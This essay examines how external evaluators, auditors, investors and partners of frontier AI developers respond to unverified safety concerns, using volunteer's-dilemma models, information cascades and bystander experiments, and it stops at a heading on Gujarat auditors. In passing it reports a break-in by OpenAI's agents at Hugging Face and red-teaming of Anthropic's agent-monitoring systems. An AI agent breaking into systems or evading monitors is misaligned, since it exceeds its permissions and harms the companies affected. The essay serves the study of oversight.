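# How External Evaluators and Partners Respond to Unverified Concerns About an AI Developer

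## What outsiders hear about an AI developer and what they can do with it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, know much more about the safety of those systems than outsiders do. Other organisations test their models, audit their practices, invest in them, rent them computers or resell their products. People in these organisations sometimes hear that something is wrong inside the developer and cannot yet tell whether it is true. An unverified concern is a claim of this kind that the hearer has neither confirmed nor refuted. Verifying it means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the person who made it.

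An outsider who hears a concern about an AI developer can check it, pass it on or let it drop. Contracts, money and doubt about the claim are all reasons to let it drop, and the belief that someone else has heard it and is better placed to act may be another. Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders take each course, so most of the evidence comes from related fields and a handful of cases.

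Until recently, most outside testing meant querying a model through an external interface before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Evaluators who work inside a developer, here called embedded assessors, will hear things that nobody learns by querying a model from outside.

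### Four kinds of outsider

An external evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices, but sees only what the developer allows. Evaluators that receive only the finished model see the least. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this matters because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the controls and norms around the model as on the model itself. Embedded assessors see more, but still far from everything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents, and says this does not amount to employee-like access.

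Evaluators answer to their own boards and funders and, if they publish, to their readers. Many take no fee from the developer, but they can lose access if they antagonize it, because they have no legal claim to the next model. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers give it access to models and free use of them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

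An auditor vouches for something to people who cannot check it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The paper sets out four levels of audit according to how much the auditor takes on trust, with auditors at the lower levels relying heavily on information from the company. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out material deception, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. So an auditor who hears that a developer's document is false may well be relying on other documents from the same developer. Auditors answer to the client, to whoever relies on their opinion and, in established professions, to a regulator. They can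 lose the client if they report a concern, but they can also lose their reputation if it later emerges that they kept quiet.

An investor sees accounts, forecasts, whatever else management chooses to present, and anything its contract entitles it to. Brundage and colleagues count investors among the outsiders who have little ability to scrutinise the systems whose risks they bear. An investor answers to the people whose money it manages. Its incentives conflict, because it would badly want to know privately if a safety claim were false but would lose money once everyone else found out.

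A partner is a company with a commercial tie to the developer, such as a cloud provider, a distributor or a large customer. It sees its own side of the dealings, so a cloud provider knows how much computing the developer buys from it, and a customer knows how the product behaves in its own offices. A partner answers to its shareholders and customers, and it could lose revenue or, if it has built products on the developer's model, access to that model.

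One company can hold two of these roles. Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September 2026. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

### How a concern arrives

Outsiders hear of a concern most directly when an employee mentions it to them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes an anonymous line for employees, open at all hours since April 2024, and affirms their right to report to government agencies. Talking to an outside assessor, however, can involve the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under the terms of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, assessors approached by an employee outside the pre-approved group must involve OpenAI before any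 substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to further staff, but an assessor who has heard only part of a concern cannot ask for the rest without letting the company know that somebody has approached them.

Staff may also stop talking. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, wrote to its oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This comes from their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and they are in dispute with the company. If they are right, outsiders will hear fewer concerns, and in less detail.

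Other concerns come through leaks and the press, and the hearer usually cannot question the source. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the work of the team that assessed catastrophic risks among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had not disbanded the team, and who named the person to whom its research leaders report. Both accounts may well describe the same reorganisation. A partner who read both would know that something had changed but not whether it mattered.

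Finally, an evaluator may find an anomaly in its own tests. METR's assessment at Anthropic found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This kind of concern is the easiest to act on because the evaluator holds the evidence, but an anomaly can still mislead. If a model's score differs from the developer's published figure, the figure may be false, or the two tests may have used different settings.

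### Likelihood, gravity and checkability

Three things matter when deciding what to do with a concern: how likely it is to be true, how serious it would be if true, and how easily someone can check it. People tend to confuse these and often reason badly as a result. For example, "it's probably nothing" is a statement only about likelihood.

How likely a concern is to be true depends on whether the source saw the problem firsthand or heard about it, how specific the claim is, and what the source gains by making it. Two people who repeat the same colleague's story count as one source. Concerns range in seriousness from a mislabelled chart to a concealed danger in a model that millions of people use.

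Outsiders most easily overlook whether a concern can be checked, which depends on whether a record exists that would settle the matter, who holds it, and whether asking for it would expose the source. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors work by verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims. A concern that contradicts such a claim is a better candidate for checking than a general complaint like "The safety culture has gone downhill." A public dispute in December 2026 shows the difficulty. Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised, and OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the matter. Neither side identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*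 (2026) noted, so third parties had nothing definite to look up.

The same concern can also be easy for one hearer to check and impossible for another. Even embedded assessors are limited in what they can check. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could not query the model involved when they investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face.

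The right response to a concern depends on how likely it is to be true, how serious it would be, and how easily it can be checked. If a concern has a one-in-twenty chance of being true, would be very serious, and could be settled in an hour with the right log file, that is enough reason to spend the hour but not to issue a press release. Much of the disagreement about whether somebody "should have acted" on a rumour goes away once people specify which action they mean.

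### What a hearer can do

The possible responses run roughly from the least to the most committing:

1. Do nothing.
2. Ask the developer. This costs little and gives the company a chance to explain, but it also warns the company and may expose the source. The formal version is to request an attestation, a signed or official statement by the developer that a particular fact is true.
3. Investigate, for instance by requesting logs, rerunning a test or interviewing other staff. Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
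4. Qualify or withhold an assessment. An evaluator can write that it could not confirm a claim. An investor can do something similar by delaying its money or attaching a condition to it.
5. Go to the developer's board. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act. Transluce's agreement gives it a route to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions.
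6. Go to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for particularly serious or unresolved concerns when other mechanisms have failed.
7. Publish. Making a concern or finding public is disclosure, and the hearer cannot take it back.
8. End the relationship. The hearer gives up its access and most of its influence, and if it leaves without explanation, other people learn very little.

The order is only approximate. A customer can let a contract lapse more quietly than it can write to a regulator, and some professions oblige their members to report early. It may also be unclear who should receive a report. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observed that a flaw in a model's interface affects every company that builds on that interface, and that there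 is no settled rule about whom the finder should tell.

### When silence is right

Some concerns are false. The employees who ran a test may lose their reputations over a colleague's misunderstanding, and people will be more sceptical of the next warning, which may be sound. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, provided that the company gains no undue influence over the conclusions.

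Confidentiality also helps evaluators gain access, because developers admit them partly on the understanding that they will keep secrets. For the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each developer approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The public learned less than METR did, but more than it would have if the developers had not taken part. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer may hesitate to host assessors partly for fear that the assessors will uncover embarrassing or unlawful conduct. An evaluator that regularly published things it heard informally would confirm that fear for every developer.

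These arguments are strong reasons not to publish an unverified concern, but much weaker reasons not to check it. Outsiders can ask a discreet question or request a log without accusing anyone or breaking a confidence, although this can still endanger a source whom the developer could identify from the question. Outsiders can therefore often justify keeping a concern from the public even when they could not justify failing to check it.

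### Why hearers stay silent

Two ideas from social psychology explain why a group may fail to act when one person alone would have. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. Pluralistic ignorance means that each person privately has doubts but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Diffusion of responsibility can occur even when everyone is convinced that the concern is true, because each person thinks someone else should act. Pluralistic ignorance weakens the conviction itself. The evaluator sees that the investors seem untroubled, the investors see that the evaluator has raised no alarm, and each side becomes less sure of its own doubts. Confidentiality probably makes this worse, because people who aren't allowed to discuss a developer with each other can see only that the others appear calm.

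Fear of retaliation is a separate reason for silence. A frightened evaluator may know that speaking up is its job but expect to lose access, contracts or a career for doing it. At a workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor of AI systems, named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers auditors face. A contractual bar on speaking can silence even someone who feels responsible, has no doubts and is not afraid. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a bar in Apollo Research's terms under which Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

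Silence alone is not evidence of diffusion of responsibility, because all of these causes look the same from outside, and so does reasonable disbelief by someone who considered the claim. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change the behaviour. An evaluator that acts once it learns nobody else has heard the claim was probably relying on others. If it stays silent even then, and speaks only once its access is secure, fear is the better explanation.

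### An example: the test in the release document

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model with a document, usually called a system card, that describes the safety tests the developer ran. According to the card, one of these tests checked whether the final version of the model would help plan a cyberattack. An employee says the team ran that test only on an earlier version.

Three outsiders hear this in the same week. The employee tells an embedded evaluator in a brief conversation. An investor hears it over dinner from a friend of the employee. An engineer at the developer mentions it on a call to an account manager at the developer's cloud provider. None of the three has seen a record, and each has some reason to think the others have heard the story.

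The employee may be right, but another team may have repeated the test without the employee's knowledge, or the two versions may differ so little that the result carries over. If the claim is true and the versions do differ, customers and governments are relying on a test that nobody ran on the model in use. The developer's test logs should show the date and the model version, so someone with access could probably settle the factual question in an afternoon.

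The evaluator may be able to request those logs, at some risk to the employee and to its own standing. The investor can ask management but would have to rely on management's word. The cloud provider's usage records might show that the developer ran something large that week, though probably not which test or on which model, and its contract may forbid it to look more closely. The evaluator can get closest to the evidence, but it depends on the developer's goodwill for its next assessment.

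## Theory: when staying silent is each hearer's best choice

The evaluator, the investor and the cloud provider in the example each have some reason to think the other two have heard about the missing test. Suppose all three believe the story and want the problem fixed, and a single report to the developer's board would be enough. Whoever reports uses up time and goodwill, and the other two benefit without doing anything. Each would rather report than leave the problem unfixed, but would prefer that someone else report.

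*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game in which no choice is best regardless of what the others do. A hearer does best to report if nobody else will, and to stay silent if somebody else will. Diekmann links the bad outcome, in which everybody stays silent, to diffusion of responsibility. But a hearer can feel fully obliged to act and still gamble that someone else will. *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) treats that gamble as a separate mechanism and uses "diffusion of responsibility" only for a weakened sense of duty.

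### The volunteer's dilemma

Each hearer gains b if at least one hearer reports, and any hearer that reports loses k, where k is smaller than b. The n hearers decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. A hearer that reports therefore gets b − k for certain, while one that stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 reports and nothing otherwise.

In some equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no hearer could do better by changing only its own choice, one hearer reports and the rest rely on it. But identical hearers who cannot talk to each other have no way to settle which one reports. If they all behave alike in equilibrium, each must report with a probability between zero and one, because each would do better to stay silent if the others were certain to report, and to report if the others were certain to stay silent.

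Call the probability that a hearer stays silent s. The other n − 1 hearers all stay silent with probability s^(n−1), so silence is worth b(1 − s^(n−1)) on average. A hearer will leave the choice to chance only if reporting and silence are worth the same:

b − k = b(1 − s^(n−1))

This simplifies to s^(n−1) = r, where r is k/b, the burden of reporting divided by its benefit. Each hearer then stays silent with probability r^(1/(n−1)), and nobody reports with probability r^(n/(n−1)).

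As n rises, each hearer becomes more likely to stay silent. The chance that nobody reports also rises, from r² with two hearers towards r with very many, because the extra people who could report don't make up for each one's greater reluctance. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020), which applies the game to people who pass an injured person while leaving a room, likewise finds that the chance that anyone helps approaches 1 − r in a large crowd. If the burden of reporting is 1% of its benefit, even a very large crowd fails to report only about 1% of the time, so the dilemma matters mostly when the burden is large relative to the benefit. Ginzburg (2025) notes in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* that laboratory experiments support the prediction about individuals but mostly not the one about the group.

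### Adding doubt about the claim

Diekmann's players know that the benefit is real, but people who hear an unverified concern don't know whether it is true. The extension below therefore adds a probability that the concern is true and a penalty for accusing someone wrongly. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the published literature.

Let q be the chance that the claim is true, h the harm that a true report prevents, c the cost of reporting, and f the penalty for a false accusation. The harm h is measured by how much the hearer cares about it, so an outsider that is indifferent to the public has a small h. A report does good only if the claim is true, so its expected benefit is qh. The reporter always pays c, and pays f as well if the claim is false, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q)f. This gives

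r = (c + (1 − q)f) / (qh)

and the formulas for silence stay the same.

If h = 100, c = 2, f = 10 and the claim has a 20% chance of being true, a report has an expected benefit of 20 and an expected loss of 10, so r is 0.5. If a check raises the chance to 80%, the expected benefit rises to 80, the expected loss falls to 4, and r drops to 0.05.

| Number of hearers | Each stays silent, q = 0.2 | Nobody reports, q = 0.2 | Each stays silent, q = 0.8 | Nobody reports, q = 0.8 |
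|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Very many | close to 1 | 0.50 | close to 1 | 0.05 |

A lone hearer can't rely on anyone else to report, so they should report whenever qh > c + (1 − q)f. This is the same as q exceeding (c + f)/(h + f), which is about 0.11 with these numbers. At q = 0.2 a lone hearer should therefore report, yet five hearers with the same belief leave the claim unreported 42% of the time. The threshold depends heavily on how serious the problem is. If the harm were a fifth as large, a lone hearer would need to be 40% sure.

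A check won't always support the claim. If it has a one-in-five chance of raising q from 0.2 to 0.8, and the hearers' original estimate was right, then the other four times in five it must lower q to 0.05 on average. At 0.05 even a lone hearer should stay silent. Suppose five outsiders hear each of 100 allegations like this one, and 20 of the allegations are true. Without a check, the outsiders report about 12 of the true ones and about 46 of the false ones. With the check, they report about 16 true ones and 4 false ones, so they catch more real problems and wrongly report far fewer people.

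But somebody has to do the checking, and each hearer would again prefer that somebody else did. Ginzburg models voters who put effort into settling a fact and pass on whatever they find to their contacts. A voter with more contacts has more people who might find the answer, but each of those people has less reason to look. As a result, better-connected voters end up better informed about facts that tend to take little effort to find, such as how a politician voted, but worse informed about facts that tend to take a long search, such as whether the politician is corrupt.

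By analogy, a group of outsiders might be good at finding out the date of a test but bad at finding out whether managers routinely hide bad results. Ginzburg's voters, however, share everything they find. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may find the answer but be unable to tell the investor, who then has to investigate from the beginning.

### Equal stakes, no communication, and a report that always works

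The model assumes that all hearers face the same costs and benefits. In practice, one of them usually has better access to the evidence or less to lose. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that such differences can help. If everyone can tell who is best placed to report, they can expect that hearer to do it. This works only if that hearer does report. The investor and the cloud provider might reasonably leave it to the evaluator to report the missing test, because the evaluator can ask for the logs, while the evaluator stays silent for its own reasons. The claim would then go unreported every time, which is worse than any result in the table.

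The model also assumes that hearers cannot talk to each other. According to Diekmann, there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when players can communicate freely. Hearers who can talk can choose one person to report. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that even when only one of the people who anonymously offer is selected to act, the chance that nobody offers still rises with the size of the group. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) analyses a version of the game in which players can watch each other but not make agreements, so they have to decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else goes first. Waiting can itself do harm if the developer releases the AI model in the meantime. Still, *Let George Do It* points out that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome this kind of problem.

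Finally, the model assumes that one report always works. If the board instead ignores half of the reports it gets, the expected benefit of reporting at q = 0.2 falls from 20 to 10. That equals the expected cost, so even a lone hearer expects no net gain from reporting.

A board might also ignore a single report but believe several. Each hearer would then be more willing to report if others did too, because each report makes the others more likely to succeed. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, study witnesses who risk retaliation, especially if their accusation fails. When a judge convicts based on the overall probability that the accused did something wrong, and the punishment is severe, each witness becomes more likely to accuse as the number of witnesses grows. Pei and Strulovici contrast this with theories of public goods, in which each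 person contributes less in a larger group. But in their model, the accusations taken together become less informative. Their result concerns witnesses who each observe a separate possible offence, so it may not carry over to several outsiders who have heard about the same one.

People may not back a report even if they believe it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models a hospital employee who reports a problem, managers who decide whether to uphold the report, and colleagues who decide whether to support it. The employee suffers if the managers reject the report. The colleagues could confirm it, but only by giving evidence that exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Legal protection for the employee doesn't shield the colleagues from that scrutiny, so in this model it can lead to more reports without increasing the share that managers uphold. The theory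 is about hospitals, and Ercole does not test it on data. But an evaluator that had already vouched for a developer's tests would be in much the same position as the colleagues, because confirming a later complaint would mean admitting that it had missed something.

### What hearers learn by comparing notes

Hearers who talk to each other can also find out what the others know. Suppose a problem has a 5% chance of existing before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 19, and an employee is three times as likely to report it if it exists as if it doesn't. One report triples the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Four independent reports multiply the original odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which raises them to 81 to 19, or 81%.

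But if four outsiders all heard the story from the same employee, there is only one report, and the chance is still 14%. Many real cases will fall between these extremes, such as when two employees saw the same log and then discussed it.

Suppose that four outsiders have heard from four different employees, but each assumes that the other three are repeating the story it heard. Each puts the chance at 14%. With the costs used above, r is 0.78 and the probability that nobody reports is 0.72. If they compared notes, they would put the chance at 81%, and the probability that nobody reports would fall to about 0.02, even if they didn't arrange who should report.

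Comparing notes can also weaken a claim. If three of the outsiders had reports like these and the fourth had equally good evidence against the claim, the chance would be 32%. If only people who are already worried can join the pool, the fourth will be left out and the claim will look stronger than it is.

The hearers need to share enough about their sources to work out whether two stories came from the same person. A frightened employee would not want them to share this, and a contract often forbids it. An information escrow, which holds confidential reports until a set condition is met, such as a second matching report, can solve part of this problem.

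### Information cascades

Outsiders who cannot tell each other what they know can still watch what the others do, and this can mislead them. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for people to ignore their own information and copy those who acted before them.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reckons that it cancels out their own tip, and goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice and so does the same, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed their own tip,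 the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after.

Investors can do the same thing with a developer. Suppose they decide in turn whether to invest, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Each has also made its own enquiries into the developer's safety practices, which point to the right answer 70% of the time. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses decisions with this structure. The first investor follows its own findings. If the second investor's findings disagree with the first one's decision, the evidence is even and it may as well toss a coin. If both invest, the third should invest too, even if its own enquiries turned up a worrying allegation, and so should everyone after it. The fiftieth investor takes the 49 earlier investments as proof of diligence,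 although the last 47 add no information about the developer.

According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, a long line of such investors settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. A single investor relying on its own enquiries would be wrong 30% of the time, so the crowd's conclusion is barely better evidence than one investor's. If 25 of these investors had shared their findings and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

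The real situation may be worse, because the investors in this model get their findings for free. An investor that has to pay for enquiries, and expects to follow the others anyway, has little reason to make any. Investors may also copy each other to protect their reputations, a motive that *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews alongside cascades. But people don't always herd. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) describes outcomes ranging from efficient sharing of information to a complete block on learning. Banerjee suggests that a group might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. For investors, this would mean finishing their enquiries before they learn who else is investing.

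The models apply less well to silence than to investment. An investment is visible, and somebody must have decided to make it. An evaluator that has said nothing about a rumour may have looked into it and dismissed it, or may never have heard it. Other people's silence should therefore reassure a hearer much less than their investment does. Hearers who find the two equally reassuring are making a mistake that these models do not include.

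### Losing access

So far the cost c has covered only the immediate trouble of making a report. An evaluator that works with a developer year after year may also lose future access by reporting, a pressure METR has acknowledged it faces.

To add this to the illustration, suppose that each future assessment is worth 2 to the evaluator, discounted so that the next one is worth 1.8 now and each later one is worth 90% of the one before. Suppose also that reporting adds a 50% chance of losing them all. The whole series is worth 18, so the expected loss is 9. With this loss added to the cost of reporting, a lone evaluator should report only if q exceeds about 0.19, up from 0.11. If five evaluators in this position have heard a claim with a 20% chance of being true, the probability that none of them reports it is 0.94.

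A check helps these evaluators less than it helped the hearers in the table. When q rises to 0.8, the chance that nobody reports falls to 0.10 for the evaluators, compared with 0.02 for those hearers. Evidence protects an evaluator against the penalty for a false accusation, but a developer may be just as annoyed by a true one. Pei and Strulovici's model is probably the closest published one, but their witnesses face a greater risk of retaliation when the accusation fails, whereas an evaluator could lose its access because the accusation succeeded.

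An evaluator in this position has a respectable argument for staying silent. Its future assessments may protect the public as well as pay its staff. If it gives up its access over a doubtful rumour about one test, there may be nobody left to notice a much worse problem next year.

The weakness of this argument is that it will apply next year as well. If the evaluator always stays silent to protect its access, the access never leads to a report, and the public gets little from it. The argument works only if the evaluator would speak up about a more serious problem, or if the developer fixes problems that the evaluator raises privately. An evaluator could make its willingness to speak up more believable by writing down in advance which problems it would report even if it lost access as a result.

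The size of the loss also depends on how much the developer risks by dropping the evaluator. Dropping a well-known evaluator right after a critical report invites questions from customers and governments. The developer can drop an obscure evaluator, or quietly decline to renew a pilot, with much less risk.

### How to tell these explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses when one hearer acts. Suppose an investor publicly pulls out over a safety concern. If the other investors had been counting on somebody to raise it, they can now stay silent because somebody has. If they were in a cascade, they should take their own doubts more seriously, and some may pull out too. Some may also pull out if they had been waiting for someone to join them in making an accusation. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information,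 so a small piece of public news could change many minds at once.

As more people hear a claim, each should become less likely to report it if they expect someone else to, but may become more likely to report it if they need others' support. An evaluator that fears losing its access should become more willing to speak when its contract is about to end for good.

The timing of a report may help show whether an outsider felt less duty to act or was betting that someone else would. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of duty could explain why people in larger groups help less often, but not why they help later. Someone who is betting on others will wait to see whether anyone else acts first, and may then act after all. So if an outsider reports a concern months after hearing it, with no new evidence and no change in its contract, it may have been waiting for someone else to report it.

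These tests will often be hard to apply to real cases, because outsiders rarely know who else has heard a rumour, and an investigator looking back may not be able to find out.

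## Experiments on bystanders and auditors

Outsiders who hear a rumour about an AI developer rarely know who else has heard it. In an experiment, researchers can control how many other people seem to have heard and then count how many participants act. The best-known experiments of this kind used students and staged emergencies, which differ greatly from a doubtful claim about a safety test. A later experiment in India resembles that situation much more closely because it used real audit firms that depended on the companies they audited.

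### A seizure over an intercom

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment prompted by a murder in New York whose witnesses had reportedly failed to call the police. Darley and Latané put each student alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His microphone cut out after about two minutes. Some students believed nobody else was listening, and others believed one or four more students were. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room and find an assistant at the end of the hall.

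| Other listeners | Students tested | Average time to report | Reported before the microphone cut out | Chance that at least one listener would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 52 seconds | 85% | 85% |
| One | 26 | 93 seconds | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 166 seconds | 31% | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper to the percentages beside it, and assumes that listeners act independently. Students who thought others were also listening were much less likely to act, but the extra listeners almost exactly made up for this. Help would still have come later, because after 45 seconds there was about an even chance that a lone listener had acted, but no chance that anyone in a group of five would have.

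By elimination, the belief that other people could act explains the difference between the groups. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain it, because the students could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting. Doubt about the seizure can't explain it either. About a third of the students later said it had crossed their minds that the seizure was fake, but such thoughts were no more common in the larger groups.

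Darley and Latané suggest that this belief may have led the students to feel less obliged to help, to expect less blame for not helping, or to assume that somebody was already helping. The experiment cannot show whether students felt less obliged or gambled that somebody else would help, as players do in Diekmann's game.

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups also said that knowing others were listening had not affected them, but the reporting rates contradict this. An evaluator that says it never relied on anyone else may likewise be sincere but wrong.

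In one variation, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. If people leave a problem to whoever is best qualified, this should have reduced reporting, but all five students in this variation reported the seizure. Five people are too few to show much, and Darley and Latané point out that anyone can walk down a hall and find the experimenter, whatever their training. Getting a developer's test logs is different, because an embedded evaluator may be able to obtain them when an investor cannot.

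### A room filling with smoke

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley let participants see each other. Students sat in a waiting room filling in a questionnaire while smoke came in through a vent. Some were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and some sat with two other students who knew no more than they did. Most of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but few of those with the actors did. In five of the eight groups without actors, nobody reported the smoke, even after it had filled the room.

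Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, and each student could see that the others had stayed in their seats. Pluralistic ignorance fits this result better than diffusion of responsibility does, because the students would have been in danger themselves if there had been a fire. But the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations as well as the intercom experiment does. The students also knew that somebody else could report the smoke, so some of them may have left it to the others.

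The two experiments differ most in how likely the group as a whole was to act. A group of five listeners who couldn't observe each other was about as likely as a single listener to get help to the victim before his microphone cut out, but groups of three who could watch each other raised the alarm less often than one person alone. This suggests that a group of outsiders is less likely to act on a rumour when its members see each other carry on as normal than when they only know that others have heard it. An investor who sees an evaluator publish a routine report on a developer and concludes that the evaluator has dismissed the rumour is in much the same position as the students in the smoke experiment.

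### Emergencies that people recognise

In *The Bystander-Effect*, a later meta-analysis, Fischer and colleagues (2011) found that the presence of other people did less to discourage helping when the emergency was dangerous. One likely reason is that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly. A claim that a developer tested the wrong version of a model may concern something very dangerous, but it doesn't look like an emergency to the person who hears it, so this finding offers little reassurance that they will act.

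*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, published online in 2019) examined street-camera footage of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander usually intervened. The study is observational, so nobody assigned people to large or small crowds, and the fights that draw a crowd may differ from those that don't. The footage also can't show whether a particular bystander would have stepped in sooner if nobody else had been there. It is good evidence that crowds often help, but it doesn't contradict the finding that each person in a crowd holds back, since both were true of the listeners on the intercom.

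### The volunteer's dilemma with real players

In theory, as the group in a volunteer's dilemma grows, each player becomes less likely to volunteer and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested both predictions in a laboratory. Each player received 1 unit if anyone in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. Volunteering therefore cost a quarter of the 0.8 units that each player gained from having a volunteer.

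Players in larger groups did volunteer less often, but larger groups also ended up without a volunteer less often, not more. The table compares the theory with a model that *Application*, a reanalysis of the same data, fitted to the players' choices. The fitted figures are estimates, not raw rates. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, assuming players choose independently.

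| Group size | Each volunteers, theory | Each volunteers, fitted | Nobody volunteers, theory | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In a group of 12, the theory predicts failure about three times as often as the fitted model does. Goeree and colleagues explain the gap by adding noise to the theory, so that players usually choose the option that pays more on average but sometimes choose the other, especially when the two pay nearly the same. This moves each player's rate of volunteering towards 50%. In a large group, where the theory predicts very little volunteering, the noise produces extra volunteers, which makes failure less likely because the group needs only one.

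Some players volunteered much more readily than others, so noise isn't the whole explanation. According to *Application*, Goeree and colleagues also considered that some people enjoy volunteering for its own sake and that others dislike volunteering when somebody else already has.

The effect of group size may not be consistent. In *Yes, I’ll do it* (2019), people played the game once, in groups ranging from 3 to about 100. Their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged them only in the smallest groups. In most versions of the game, they volunteered more often than the theory predicts.

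These results are reassuring about whether a widely shared rumour will be reported, but they may not apply to organisations. A student in a laboratory can volunteer on a whim, whereas an organisation's proposal to report something usually goes through managers and lawyers, any of whom can stop it. This review may well remove the impulsive volunteering that helped the large groups, in which case organisations would behave closer to the theory's predictions than the students did. That is a guess, since the experiments tested individuals.

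### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

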